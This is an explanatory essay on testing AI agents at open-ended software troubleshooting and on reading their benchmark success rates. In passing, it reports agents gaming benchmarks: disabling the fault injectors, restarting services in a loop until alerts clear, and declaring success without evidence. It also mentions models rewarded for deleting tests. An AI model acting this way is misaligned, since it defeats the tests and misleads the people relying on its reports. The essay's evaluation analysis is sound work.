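# Testing AI agents on open-ended engineering troubleshooting, and how to read their success rates

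## What makes a troubleshooting task open-ended

Troubleshooting is finding out why a system isn't working properly and fixing it. In software, it starts from a visible symptom, such as a crash or a slow network, and aims at the root cause, the fault that produces the symptom and whose removal ends it. Engineers used to do all of this themselves, but AI companies now give a growing share of it to agents, which are AI models that use tools to run commands and read logs over many steps. Some of these companies also publish a success rate, the share of attempts that count as successes under a stated rule. The value of such a rate depends first on what the agent had to do.

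Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay on how much of its own work the company now gives to its Claude models, describes one example. A routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, each a run of the program that fits an AI model to its data. The jobs ran on a cluster, a large group of networked computers that share the work. While the crashes were still happening, an engineer asked Claude to investigate, giving it little more than some text and access to the cluster. Claude worked through the running jobs and tested one environment setting at a time. (An environment setting is a named value that a program reads from its surroundings, usually when it starts, and that can change its behavior without any change to the code.) A single obscure debugging flag, a setting developers switch on to get extra checks or more detailed logs, had triggered the crashes. Claude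 reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix in about two hours by Anthropic's account, compared with the normal two to three days.

This case is a good example of open-ended troubleshooting because the engineer supplied so little. It is a single success chosen by the company that sells the model, so it is not evidence of how often such attempts succeed.

### Goal, method and test

A task is more open-ended the more its setter withholds of three things: the goal, the method, and the test that will show whether the work succeeded. This definition is more exact than the way people usually use the term. Anthropic describes a series of assignments that its employees progress through as they gain experience, and its three examples fit this definition well. They appear below with the training-job crash and an item from SWE-bench, a standard test of software engineering for AI models.

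| Task | Goal | Method | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The export button isn't working, please fix it" | Supplied | Nearly obvious | Obvious: press the button |
| A SWE-bench item | Supplied | Withheld | Fixed in advance, hidden from the agent |
| Tens of thousands of crashing training jobs | Supplied | Withheld | Partial: the crashes should stop, but nobody knows the cause |
| "Investigate why the network slows down under heavy load" | Supplied | Withheld | Mostly missing |
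| "What should the team build next quarter?" | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |

A SWE-bench item gives the agent a real open-source codebase and a real bug report. The agent must write a code change that fixes the issue, and the grader runs the project's own tests on it. The agent does not see those tests, but they exist before it starts, and whether it passes does not depend on anyone's opinion of its reasoning. The format also guarantees that the fault is in this codebase and that a code edit will fix it. The training-job crash came with no such guarantee. Its trigger was a setting, so an agent could have spent a long time looking for a mistake in the training code.

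Models' scores on SWE-bench rose from low single digits to close to 100% within two years. This is a large improvement on well-specified tasks, which state what to produce and come with a test of whether the agent produced it. The scores don't show how well models do when there is no such test.

"Investigate why the network is slow" is open-ended partly because it comes with no ready-made test of whether an explanation is correct. If an agent blames one overloaded switch, the team can replace it and see whether the network speeds up, but the result may not settle whether the agent was right. Traffic may have been lighter that afternoon, or the new switch may have moved the congestion to another part of the network. The team would have to design its own experiment to check the explanation.

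An open-ended troubleshooting task gives a symptom or a goal, but neither the method nor a description of the right answer. Someone else has already decided that the problem is worth solving. Deciding what to build next quarter is different from troubleshooting because the goal itself is missing. Anthropic says that in engineering, "humans supply the goal, but they no longer need to supply the method," but that large gaps remain between Claude and skilled people in choosing goals.

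Open-endedness is separate from difficulty. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it tests how much the model can speed up code that trains a small AI system without failing any of a fixed set of correctness checks. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code four times faster, so the task is hard, but the goal and the measure of success are both fixed. A slow network with no obvious cause is a more open-ended problem, yet the fix may be as easy as reconnecting a loose cable. When Anthropic charts Claude's success on different kinds of work, it nevertheless puts "open-ended problems" on a single scale, above trivial, routine and substantial tasks. That is a reasonable way to sort a company's workload, since vague problems tend to be harder, but a high success rate in the top tier could come partly from tasks that were vague and easy.

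### The troubleshooting loop

A language model only produces text, so to troubleshoot anything it needs a harness, which is software that gives it tools and memory and sets limits. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on hacking challenges, for example, the harness let the model call tools and run commands on a Linux machine much as a person would. The harness runs each command and returns the output, and the model decides what to do next.

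The agent can then work in a loop. It observes the symptom and any related records, forms a hypothesis about the cause, and chooses the next check, ideally one that would distinguish between the remaining hypotheses. Then it changes one thing and observes the result. If the symptom goes away, the agent still has to restore the suspected cause to check that the failure returns, and confirm that the proposed fix prevents it. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that diagnose faults in cloud systems. One of its agents follows a simple form of this loop, in which it reasons, calls a tool, reads the result and reasons again. The paper contrasts this with an agent that first writes an investigation plan, then works through it and adjusts it as results come in. The first agent can respond to each new clue without having committed to a long plan,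 while the second is meant to explore more deliberately and repeat itself less.

Testing one setting at a time, as Claude did, is the simplest form of the intervening step. Suppose the crashing jobs have 20 on-off settings that might matter. Switching each one in turn takes at most 20 checks, while trying every combination would take 2^20, a little over a million. But testing one at a time fails if either of two settings is enough to cause the crash by itself. Switching off only one of them never stops the crash, so neither appears to be a cause.

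Intermittent crashes are worse because a clean run after a change means very little. If a faulty job crashes on one run in five, it will still produce 13 clean runs in a row more than 5% of the time (0.8^13 ≈ 0.055), and the chance drops below 5% only at 14. An agent that stops after two or three clean runs will often report a fix when the fault remains. Claude could reproduce the crash reliably, which matters because a single run after a change is then informative.

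### A large search and an early mistake

Most hard failures don't come with a list of 20 settings. Riddell and colleagues note that in a system built from many services, a single failure can cascade, so that the symptom appears far from its cause. For example, a slow database makes one service time out, that service holds up the login page, and the user reports that login is broken. Logs, performance measurements and traces of individual requests are meant to help, but there can be so many that they overwhelm both automated tools and human operators. OpenAI gives a similar reason for testing its models on debugging: many debugging tasks require searching through a lot of information, though they need no new infrastructure.

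*Core dump epidemiology*, by the OpenAI engineer Bronson (2026), illustrates this in practice. People led the investigation it describes, with ChatGPT as a helper, so it doesn't measure what an agent can do alone, but every step of the loop went wrong at least once. A data service behind ChatGPT had begun to crash in a way that looked impossible. An ordinary function would finish and then jump to an address that held no program code. The team did not know when the memory got corrupted, and an overwhelming number of functions might have corrupted it. The fault could also have been in the compiler, a shared library or the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system).

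The team sensibly ruled out faulty hardware early on, because the crashes came from several regions and several types of machine, and one broken machine could not have caused them all. They spent days reconstructing a single crash, then read kernel source code and ran stress tests, but made no progress.

The team had assumed, without noticing, that there was only one fault. They discovered the mistake when they stopped studying individual crashes and had ChatGPT write a script to sort every crash from the previous year by type, which revealed two separate groups. One group was scattered across many regions. The other came from a single region and had a clear start date, and the team traced it to one physical computer whose processor was making errors. The scattered crashes had seemed to rule out a hardware fault, while the hardware crashes had seemed to rule out the cause of the scattered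 ones, a library that C++ programs use to clean up after an error.

A wrong early guess wastes more than the hours spent on one bad lead, because every later check relies on it. The team had counterexamples to every theory it considered, but these were sound observations about the wrong bug. An agent that treats its own earlier conclusions as settled facts can make the same mistake, and a longer run gives it more time to build on that mistake.

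The remaining bug was 18 years old, and it shows why a plausible mechanism still needs checking. The library left some data unprotected for one machine instruction, or roughly 10^-10 seconds. If the operating system interrupted the program in that gap, it could overwrite the data. The team first thought this must be too rare to matter, so they estimated the rate. Interruptions came about every 10^-2 seconds of processor time, so the chance of one landing in the gap was about 10^-8 for each error the library cleaned up. One overloaded machine could go through 10^4 such errors a second, which gives one crash every 10^4 seconds, or a little under three hours. Across the fleet, this was more than enough to account for the dozen or so crashes the team saw each day.

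### Answers that nobody can recognise

Anyone can tell whether a broken export button has been fixed. But a person who asks for help with an unexplained failure usually doesn't know what the answer looks like, which is how Anthropic describes its most open-ended tasks. They will judge the agent's report by whether it convinces them, and a wrong report can be quite convincing.

*CloudIR-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can work out causes from written reports of cloud incidents. In one incident, users could not upload files. The model named the right symptom but blamed a generic problem with a "backend service, API, or database". The actual cause was a configuration change in a load balancer, the component that directs users' traffic to one set of servers or another. The answer still scored well because the automatic measures counted words shared with the correct explanation. Explanations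 of incidents tend to take the form "A due to B", where A is the symptom and B is the cause, so a model can get credit for repeating the symptom even if it invents the cause. These models could not inspect the systems, so the errors may overstate how often a working agent would guess. A human reader is a better judge than a word count, but a reader who doesn't know the cause has a similar problem, because they can check only the symptom, which they already knew. Even a correct cause may be a lucky guess, since Lyu (2026) found in *Cloud-OpsBench* that an agent can name the right cause without having traced the failure.

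A troubleshooting task may not even have a single right answer. The old library bug caused no crashes at OpenAI until Bronson and colleagues changed their own code so that each interruption used slightly more memory. Switching to a different library ended the crashes, but undoing that change would probably have ended them too. Presumably the debugging flag in Anthropic's incident was also harmless until the upgrade. Whether the root cause was the flag or something in the new software depends on who is asking and what they can change.

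Reproducing the failure is the best way to solve this problem. If the crash appears whenever the flag is on and disappears whenever it is off, the engineer can confirm the finding without understanding the flag. In effect, the agent has built the test that the task lacked. Bronson's team sent the library's maintainers a small program that triggers the old bug, along with a fix. But reproduction isn't always possible. The faulty processor never failed under controlled conditions, even after several weeks of stress tests, and the evidence against it was that the crashes ended when the team took the machine out of service. Most engineers would reasonably accept that evidence, but it is weaker than a reproduction, and a strict scoring rule might exclude it.

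Two companies have measured how well their models do this kind of work. Anthropic reports that in May 2026 Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended tasks its staff gave it, 50 percentage points more than six months earlier. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, scored 78.05% on a test of 41 real bugs from its own research experiments. The two figures measure different things. Anthropic's is the share of everyday working sessions between its staff and Claude that another Claude model judged successful, while OpenAI's is a score on a fixed set of bugs that its researchers had already solved.

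## Choosing the failures and building the test environment

Anthropic could count its staff's everyday requests, and OpenAI had a store of old bugs from its own research. Most outside researchers have neither, so they have to find or cause failures themselves. They must also decide how much of the broken system to let the agent see and what to tell it about the problem. Their benchmarks (shared sets of test tasks with a fixed way of scoring) mostly cover site reliability engineering, the job of keeping online services running. They publish their cases and rules, so their work shows how much these choices can change a success rate.

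### Where the failures come from

The simplest way to get a failure is fault injection, in which the tester breaks a working system on purpose and so knows the root cause before the agent starts. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) injects faults into small cloud applications. One problem gives a mock social network's user service the wrong network port, which makes users' requests fail.

Injection is also easy to vary. Clark and colleagues can combine 47 kinds of fault with 139 services to make 3,623 workable pairs, about 40 times the 90 problems they have checked from start to finish. Each problem needs checking because an injected fault may have no effect on the system or may damage it permanently. *SRE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark where new faults keep arriving while the agent works, adds a fault to its catalog only after a trial run has produced the intended failure and the system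 has recovered.

The main objection to injected faults is that they can be too easy to find. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (2025) reports that in most cases in popular public datasets, the broken service also shows the strongest symptom. An agent can then pick the service with the worst-looking graph without working out how the failure spread. These datasets tend to lack cases where the strongest symptom appears somewhere else, such as a slow database that shows up as a broken login page.

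Some injected faults aren't really defects. Companies test whether their systems survive trouble with chaos-engineering tools, which kill processes or drop network traffic. Clark and colleagues object that the only true fix for such a fault is to switch off the tool. In two earlier benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench, an agent could find the fault injectors running beside the application and disable them. Clark also worked on ITBench, so the criticism doesn't come only from a rival. SREGym hides its injectors from the agent and uses faults that an engineer could repair, such as wrong settings and buggy code.

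Archived incidents avoid much of this artificiality. The records come from a system that people were using, and they include everything else that was going on at the time. *Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents* describes a Microsoft system, RCACopilot, that reached an accuracy of up to 76.6% on a year of the company's own incidents. (It had to predict the category of the root cause, which is easier than explaining a failure from scratch.)

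An archive can only include a failure if someone worked out the cause, so the hardest ones are left out. *OpenRCA* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), for example, began with 1,753 failure records from an annual competition and cut the larger datasets down until 412 remained. Three experienced engineers then checked whether the data supported each recorded cause. They removed cases where they could find no cause in the data, where data was missing, or where the evidence pointed to a different cause, which left 335.

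Removing unanswerable questions is sensible, but an on-call engineer can't skip incidents with poor logs. The engineers also started from the recorded answer and looked for evidence to support it, which is much easier than finding the answer. Some of the remaining cases may therefore be nearly impossible to solve without already knowing the cause.

The other weakness of an archive is contamination, meaning the model may have seen the incident and its answer during training. Microsoft released the OpenRCA data in January 2025, according to the project's web page, *OpenRCA* (2025), so any recent model could have trained on it. A model might then answer correctly from memory, and the score alone won't show whether it did. Private archives are safer, but outsiders can't check the results. A compromise is to publish some cases and hide the rest. A newer version of ITBench does this with 19 of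 its 59 incidents, according to SuanNi, in *First Enterprise IT Ops Agent Benchmark Shows Claude Leads*.

Live incidents are the most realistic test cases because nobody knows the cause yet. The crashing training jobs at Anthropic were one example. But once Claude had found the debugging flag, no other agent could try the same problem under the same conditions, so nobody can say how a weaker model would have done.

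Engineers may also not find the real cause of a live incident until later. *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at a large cloud provider. An engineer saw the number of active database sessions fall from 391 to 52 and blamed the database. Half an hour later, a colleague reported that fixing the database hadn't helped. The real cause was a container (a self-contained package in which a program runs) whose processor use had jumped from 1.6% to 98%. If a tester had recorded the first diagnosis as the correct answer, an agent that blamed the container would have been marked wrong.

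### Fixed records

After choosing a failure, the tester must decide how to present it. One option is to give the agent the records as files, so every agent sees the same evidence and nobody has to rebuild the broken system for each attempt.

OpenRCA's 335 cases come from a telecom system (51), a bank (136) and an online market (148), and include more than 68 GB of logs, performance measurements and traces of individual requests. The agent can write code to search the files, but it can't run a new check on the system or change anything.

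A typical question states that one part of the market system had one failure between 09:00 and 09:30 on March 20, 2022, and asks for the faulty component and the reason. The agent also receives a list of every possible component and reason, and must answer in a fixed format. The correct answer in this case is a shipping service that was overloaded with disk reads. Other questions ask for the time the failure began, and the seven question types cover every combination of component, reason and time. An answer earns a point only if every requested item is right, though the time can be off by up to a minute.

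The questions vary a lot in how much they require. In one bank case, an agent running Claude named the right server but blamed lost network packets and a possible memory leak, when the recorded reason was network latency. The answer still earned the point because that question required only the component.

In January 2025 the best score was 11.34%, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a harness Xu and colleagues had designed for the task. LLM Stats' *OpenRCA* lists a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, at 34.9%. Huang and colleagues published the most recent scores in August 2026. They ran newer models in Codex, OpenAI's general-purpose coding agent, and got 44.9% with GPT-5.5 and 46.1% with the Chinese model GLM-5.2. When they added a harness that saves lessons from earlier cases, both models reached about 58%.

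The improvement since 2025 is far too large to be luck, but small differences between these scores mean very little. Huang and colleagues tested only the last fifth of the cases and gave the three systems equal weight in the overall score. GPT-5.5 solved 6 of the 11 telecom cases (54.5%), so one more success would have raised its overall score by three points. Scores also depend on the harness. GPT-5.5 scored 31.8% in the harness from the original OpenRCA paper, 13 points less than in Codex.

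The average also hides a large difference between systems. GPT-5.5 in Codex scored above 50% on the telecom and bank cases but only 23.2% on the market cases. *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say* (Hu, Liu and Fu, 2026) makes the same criticism of the field in general, since a lead in a pooled score may hold on some systems but not others.

The test itself may cause part of the trouble with the market cases. Xu and colleagues present OpenRCA as a collection of real-world failures, but Gopal and Krishnan (2026) audited 70 market cases in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* and describe the faults as injected. Injections were typically 26.6 minutes apart, and each question covers a 30-minute window, so many windows contain traces of a neighboring fault. An agent can correctly identify that neighboring fault and still be marked wrong.

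### Running systems

With fixed records, an agent can form a hypothesis but can't test it by changing one setting and seeing what happens. Clark and colleagues argue that a static snapshot reduces troubleshooting to "log triage".

In SREGym, the agent gets a running application with simulated users. It can query logs, measurements and traces, and run commands that change the system. It has 30 minutes to submit a diagnosis in plain language, then repair the system and submit again. A judge model (an AI model that decides whether an attempt succeeded) compares the diagnosis with the known cause using nine yes-or-no questions, and a program checks whether the system has recovered.

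Some failures can be tested only in a running system. In one problem, Clark and colleagues set a hotel-booking application to give up on a request after 50 milliseconds and retry it up to 30 times. They send it 3,000 requests a second and then briefly slow its processors. The requests all time out and retry together, which keeps the application overloaded long after the processors have recovered. If every request used all its retries, 3,000 attempts a second would become 93,000. Engineers call this a metastable failure. An agent that starts after the processors have recovered won't find the original trigger still operating, and the tester has to keep watching after the repair in case the overload returns.

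Clark and colleagues also tested the agents with noise, meaning small, unrelated disturbances that clear up on their own. The software injected two every five minutes, and each lasted two minutes. The table gives the success rates without noise and then with it. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, and Stratus is an agent that researchers built for this kind of work.

| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both |
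|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6%, 62.6% | 75.6%, 76.3% | 60.7%, 53.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0%, 59.3% | 63.7%, 61.9% | 53.3%, 45.9% |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5%, 51.5% | 78.5%, 61.1% | 54.8%, 39.6% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4%, 38.1% | 40.4%, 41.9% | 27.4%, 26.7% |

The benchmark dates from May 2026 and the version of GPT-5.4 from March, so current models would probably do better. Every agent diagnosed fewer failures correctly when something irrelevant was also going wrong. The agents tended to assume that the first plausible anomaly they found was the fault, and in several cases they found evidence of the real cause but ignored it because it didn't fit that diagnosis. Bronson's team at OpenAI had a similar problem with its two overlapping bugs. A benchmark that introduces a single fault into an otherwise normal system will miss this weakness.

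SREGym also allows a rough check for contamination. Clark and colleagues took 34 of the problems from AIOpsLab and ITBench and wrote 43 similar new ones. If the agents had memorized the older problems, they should have done better on them. Without noise, Claude Code both diagnosed and repaired 60.8% of the older problems and 70.5% of the new ones. Codex also did slightly better on the new ones, while Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 did slightly worse. These results are weak evidence against memorization, since the new problems might be easier.

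Claude Code's success rate fell to 28.2% on the remaining 13 problems, which involve kinds of failure that the older benchmarks lack. The agents may be much worse at unfamiliar failures, but 13 problems seem too few for a reliable rate. Claude Code scored 48.7% on the same problems with noise, even though unrelated disturbances are unlikely to help anyone find a fault. With three runs per problem, the two rates represent 11 and 19 successes out of 39.

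A disadvantage of running systems is that no two runs are quite the same. Wang, Yu and colleagues point out in *Cloud-OpsBench* that an identical injected fault can differ in severity, duration and reach depending on what the system was doing at the time, so two agents may face different problems under the same name. *SRE-Marathon* repeats the same sequence of faults for every agent, but this doesn't guarantee that each fault will have the same effects. *Cloud-OpsBench* instead injects each fault once, saves the state of the broken system and replays recorded answers to the agent's queries, which means that agents can't attempt repairs.

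A running system is the better test of open-ended troubleshooting, despite the variation, because most of the job is changing something to test a hypothesis. Fixed records are better for comparing how well two models interpret evidence.

### ITBench and the ways agents fail

ITBench has existed in both forms. IBM's original version ran on live systems. It had 94 scenarios in site reliability, security and cost management, and the first agents succeeded on 13.8% of the reliability tasks, according to the survey *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026). Clark and colleagues report that an agent could pass 8 of its 18 repair problems just by restarting parts of the system in a loop until the alert cleared.

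In May 2026 IBM and the testing company Artificial Analysis launched a new version, ITBench-AA, with 59 incidents that people wrote based on real events. The agent has to name the parts of the system responsible for each failure. It works from offline snapshots, according to Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*, although the launch announcement, Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026), describes the models as diagnosing live systems. At launch, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47% and GPT-5.5 had 46%, according to TokenFeed's *AI can't fix your Kubernetes cluster yet*. Longer investigations didn't guarantee better answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns per task and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns.

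A success rate doesn't show why attempts failed. In *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) looked for the reasons by applying MAST, a checklist of 14 ways an agent can go wrong, to records of 310 ITBench attempts. The failures on the list concern the agent's design (such as losing track of earlier conversation), communication (such as failing to ask for clarification) or checking (such as stopping too early).

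Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest of the three models studied, averaged 2.6 of these problems per failed attempt. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, averaged 5.3, often because an early mistake led to others. Gemini's most telling problem was incorrect verification, in which the agent decides it has succeeded without proper evidence. This was 52% more common in its failed attempts than in its successful ones. Repeating a step was mostly harmless, and another model, Kimi K2, repeated steps in more than 90% of its successful attempts.

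The checklist helps identify what to improve, but its categories are less clear-cut than they appear. Sebin and colleagues call incorrect verification fatal in one part of their article and list it among the recoverable problems in another.

Scores that share a benchmark's name are also easy to misread. Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.5% on the earlier version, while the top score on the later version was 47%. The 75.5% is average recall, the share of true causes that appear anywhere in the agent's answer, and the agent could list several candidates. The later version asks for the smallest set of causes that explains the failure, which is much harder than including the true causes in a longer list.

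### Kernel crashes and failed training runs

Most of the cases so far concern applications. Failures in the operating system or the hardware are harder to stage, and the few in SREGym gave the agents a lot of trouble. In one problem, a simulated disk fault makes some reads fail. Clark and colleagues ran Stratus and Claude Code on it three times each, and no diagnosis scored above 0.22 out of 1. In every run, the agent blamed the application's error handling and did not propose looking at the disk's health reports or the kernel's messages.

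When a hardware fault is simulated, the hardware itself still works. Unless the simulation also produces the secondary signs of a failing disk, an agent that checks the disk will find it healthy and may reasonably look elsewhere. The agents here didn't check the disk, so a flaw in the simulation doesn't explain their failure.

Linux kernel crashes are useful test cases because a short program that triggers the crash provides a clear test of any repair. But Linux developers discuss and fix bugs in public, so a model's training data could include the report, discussion and final fix for almost any old crash. A test based on kernel bugs therefore needs ones that are newer than the model or that nobody has published.

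Training failures are even further from what these benchmarks cover, because OpenRCA, SREGym and ITBench all test the operation of software services rather than training runs. A silently degraded run doesn't even give the agent a crash as a symptom. It finishes normally but produces a slightly worse model, and nobody may notice for weeks.

Checking a repair also takes a lot of compute. Suppose a bug lowers a model's final accuracy by one percentage point, and random variation between runs is also about one point. A tester would need around eight runs with the bug and eight without it before the difference reached two standard errors. That would take an afternoon for a small model but isn't feasible for a large one. OpenAI avoided part of this work by using bugs that its researchers had already solved.

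### Three levels of instruction

Whatever the source of a failure, the tester can make the task more or less open-ended by changing what the agent is told. The table below shows three versions of a task based on the shipping-service failure from OpenRCA. The middle row follows the real OpenRCA question, and the other two are variations on it.

| What the agent is told | What it still has to find | Chance of a blind guess |
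|---|---|---|
| "Customers say the shop was slow this morning. Find out why." | When it happened, how many faults there were, where they were and what went wrong | No list to guess from |
| There was one failure between 09:00 and 09:30. Choose from 56 components and 15 reasons. | The component and the reason | 1 in 840 |
| "The failure is in this shipping service. Which of these 15 reasons explains it?" | The reason | 1 in 15 |

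An agent could solve the third version by noticing a jump in disk reads in the shipping service's measurements, without knowing how the services depend on each other. In the first version, it would have to establish that something was wrong, then separate the fault from the normal variation of a busy morning. A report could describe all three versions as "root cause analysis of a real outage".

The list of reasons improves the agent's odds of guessing correctly and also shows it what kinds of things go wrong. If Anthropic's engineer had given Claude a list of 15 possible causes that included "debugging flag", the problem would have been much easier. Claude could not have picked a right answer if the list had left that cause out. Testers use lists because they simplify grading, but Clark and colleagues found that grading by exact labels also marks some correct answers wrong.

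Even a vague hint about the faulty component can account for most of a method's success rate. Gopal and Krishnan tested a simple rule, which uses no AI model, on 70 of OpenRCA's market cases. It ranks components by how far their measurements depart from normal. When they limited the search to the correct type of component (physical machines, containers or services), the rule placed the faulty one in its top three 64.3% of the time. Without that hint, the figure was 14.3%, close to chance. The hint also made guessing easier, raising the success rate of random choice to 34.5%.

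Telling the agent how many faults there are is a hint that is easy to overlook. Every OpenRCA question states the number. Telling Bronson's team that there were two separate bugs would have removed the hardest part of their investigation. In SREGym, where some problems contain several faults, agents tend to find part of the explanation and stop.

AIOpsLab narrows its tasks differently, by splitting each failure into noticing the problem, locating it, explaining it and repairing it, and scoring each part separately. This shows where an agent is weak. But when an agent works on a real failure, its mistakes at one stage affect the next, and Clark and colleagues reasonably prefer to score the whole attempt.

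### When instructions help and when they hurt

One might expect more instruction always to raise the score, but a tester who prescribes a method can make things worse. Gopal and Krishnan gave GPT-5.2 the same evidence on 78 market cases and varied only the written guidance:

| Guidance | Cases solved |
|---|---|
| A fixed five-step procedure | 11 (14.1%) |
| The same procedure without the rule to prefer the earliest anomaly | 19 (24.4%) |
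| No fixed procedure | 22 (28.2%) |
| The procedure plus rules drawn from similar solved cases | 28 (35.9%) |
| Only the rules from solved cases | 33 (42.3%) |

The injected faults came so close together that the first anomaly in a window was often left over from the previous fault. The rule about the earliest anomaly could therefore mislead, even though causes come before effects. The increase from 11 cases to 28 remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, but the benefit of dropping the procedure did not, so that benefit may be partly luck.

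The same model solved from 14% to 42% of the same cases, depending on the written guidance it received. A company that improved its prompts between two tests could report a large gain even if the model hadn't changed.

Whether such rules count as cheating depends on what the test is for. Huang and colleagues compare an agent without local knowledge to a capable engineer who has just joined the team. Experienced engineers know which alarms are usually false, and many failures happen again. Huang and colleagues cite a finding that 36.2% of incidents with a written troubleshooting guide happened at least twice. An agent that will work on one company's systems for years should have access to that experience, and testing it without that access will underestimate how useful it can be.

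But the rules work because someone has already solved similar cases, so they make the score a worse guide to how the agent would handle a failure nobody has seen before, which is what open-ended troubleshooting is supposed to test. Both scores are legitimate, but they shouldn't appear in the same ranking.

### Asking questions

An engineer facing a strange failure often starts by asking someone what changed recently. Most of these tests don't let the agent do this. OpenRCA's agent receives one written question. SREGym's agent can query the system, change it and submit answers, but it has nobody to talk to.

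Sebin and colleagues found that failing to ask for clarification was strongly associated with failed attempts, especially for smaller models. They recommend that an agent facing an ambiguous request either ask about it or inspect the system without changing anything. If nobody in the test can answer questions, only the second option is useful. Such a test may even pass an agent that restarts a production database without asking and gets lucky, while failing one that stops to ask and runs out of time.

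Letting the agent ask questions is more realistic. In Huang and colleagues' example, the engineer at the cloud provider changed the diagnosis only because a colleague reported that the first repair hadn't worked. But an answer can contain the solution. If Claude had asked about recent changes to the crashing training jobs and the engineer had replied, "We upgraded this morning, and someone left a debugging flag on last month," Claude could have skipped most of the search.

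A tester could deal with this by writing down in advance what the person in the scenario knows and giving every agent the same answer to the same question. The tester should also count the questions and report the success rate with and without them, because an agent that asks ten questions before it opens a log is passing its work back to the person. Anthropic's rate comes from everyday work, where staff could say whatever they liked to Claude, so it reflects any hints they gave along the way. The scores on OpenRCA and SREGym reflect no hints beyond the original instructions.

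## Testing on a developer's own past bugs

OpenAI has built two tests from problems that delayed its own researchers. It reports the results in system cards, the documents it publishes with new models to describe their abilities and risks.

The tests appear there because faster debugging would mean faster AI research. OpenAI wants to know when a model could speed up the development of its successors, an ability it calls AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level when it matches a strong mid-career research engineer, and OpenAI then tightens its safeguards. A low score is therefore reassuring, but a test that is hard for reasons unrelated to the ability it measures can make a model look safer than it is.

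### OpenAI-Proof Q&A

The first test, OpenAI-Proof Q&A (OPQA), has 20 problems from OpenAI's research and engineering work. Each one took a team there more than a day to solve and delayed a major project by at least a day. Some affected the outcome of large training runs or product launches. The problems include unexplained drops in performance, strange measurements during training and subtle coding mistakes. The agent gets a workspace with the code and records from the original runs, and it must explain the cause of the problem. OpenAI scores the answers by pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt.

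In its card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI gives the best score as 8.33%, from GPT-5.2-Codex. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026), the best of three models was GPT-5.3-Codex, with 5.8%. The text gives no score for GPT-5.5 itself, but it can't have been above 5.8%. People sometimes quote 1.7%, which is possible, but the text doesn't confirm it.

One attempt at each of 20 problems can only produce a multiple of 5%, so OpenAI must have averaged several attempts or given partial credit. If it counted only full successes, it must have made at least six attempts at each problem. With six attempts each, 8.33% would be 10 successes in 120 attempts, 5.8% would be 7, and 1.7% would be 2.

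On that reading, three lucky attempts could explain the whole gap between the two best models. GPT-5.3-Codex also did worse on OPQA than the older GPT-5.2-Codex, which is odd because the newer model completed 80% of OpenAI's simulated network attacks and the older one only 53%. With so few successes, OPQA scores could not reliably show which model was better.

OpenAI dropped the test in July 2026. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that a review had found that some of the problems "were not solvable under test conditions", which made the overall results harder to interpret. OpenAI does not say how many problems this affected or what was wrong with them.

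A likely cause is missing evidence. Bronson's team at OpenAI found their faulty processor only by comparing a year of crashes from many regions. An agent with only the code and the records of one crash could not have found it. The people who first solve a problem can also ask colleagues, look at other systems and rerun the experiment, while an agent in a sealed workspace may be able to do none of this. The engineers who prepared OpenRCA removed cases in which the data did not support the recorded cause. OpenAI apparently made that check only after publishing several sets of scores.

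Unsolvable problems lower the highest score anyone can get. If *u* of the 20 problems were unsolvable, a model's success rate on the others was its published score multiplied by 20/(20 − *u*). The best published score, 8.33%, becomes 11% if five problems were unsolvable, 17% if ten were, and 33% if 15 were. So unless most of the problems were unsolvable, the models were probably still poor at the solvable ones, though nobody outside OpenAI can say how poor.

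The withdrawal matters more for the safety argument, because OpenAI had listed OPQA among the tests that let it rule out a High rating for GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, there were three such tests, and it beat earlier models on the other two, so the very low OPQA scores were probably an important part of the case. OpenAI was probably still right to rate both models below High, because it later gave the much stronger GPT-6 Astra a rating below High using better tests.

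### The 41-bug test

The replacement is the Internal Research Debugging Evaluation, which OpenAI was already running alongside OPQA in April. It contains 41 real bugs from the company's research experiments. Experienced researchers originally took between a few hours and several days to solve each one.

The evaluation also includes six auditing tasks, in which the agent has to rediscover a problem that researchers found in a real experiment. The problem is either misaligned behavior, where a model acted against its developers' intentions, or a bad environment, which is a flawed training setup. For example, a training exercise might accidentally reward a model for deleting the tests its code is supposed to pass. These tasks are more open-ended than ordinary troubleshooting because OpenAI doesn't give the agent a symptom to investigate or tell it what to look for.

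| Model | Date of card | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | April 2026 | No number in the text, but GPT-5.5 was not significantly better |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Median score of 50.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | "Meaningfully" better than GPT-5.5, shown as a curve instead of one number |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 78.05%, "meaningfully" better than GPT-5.6 Sol |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | September 2026 | Slightly below the GPT-5.6 models they replaced |

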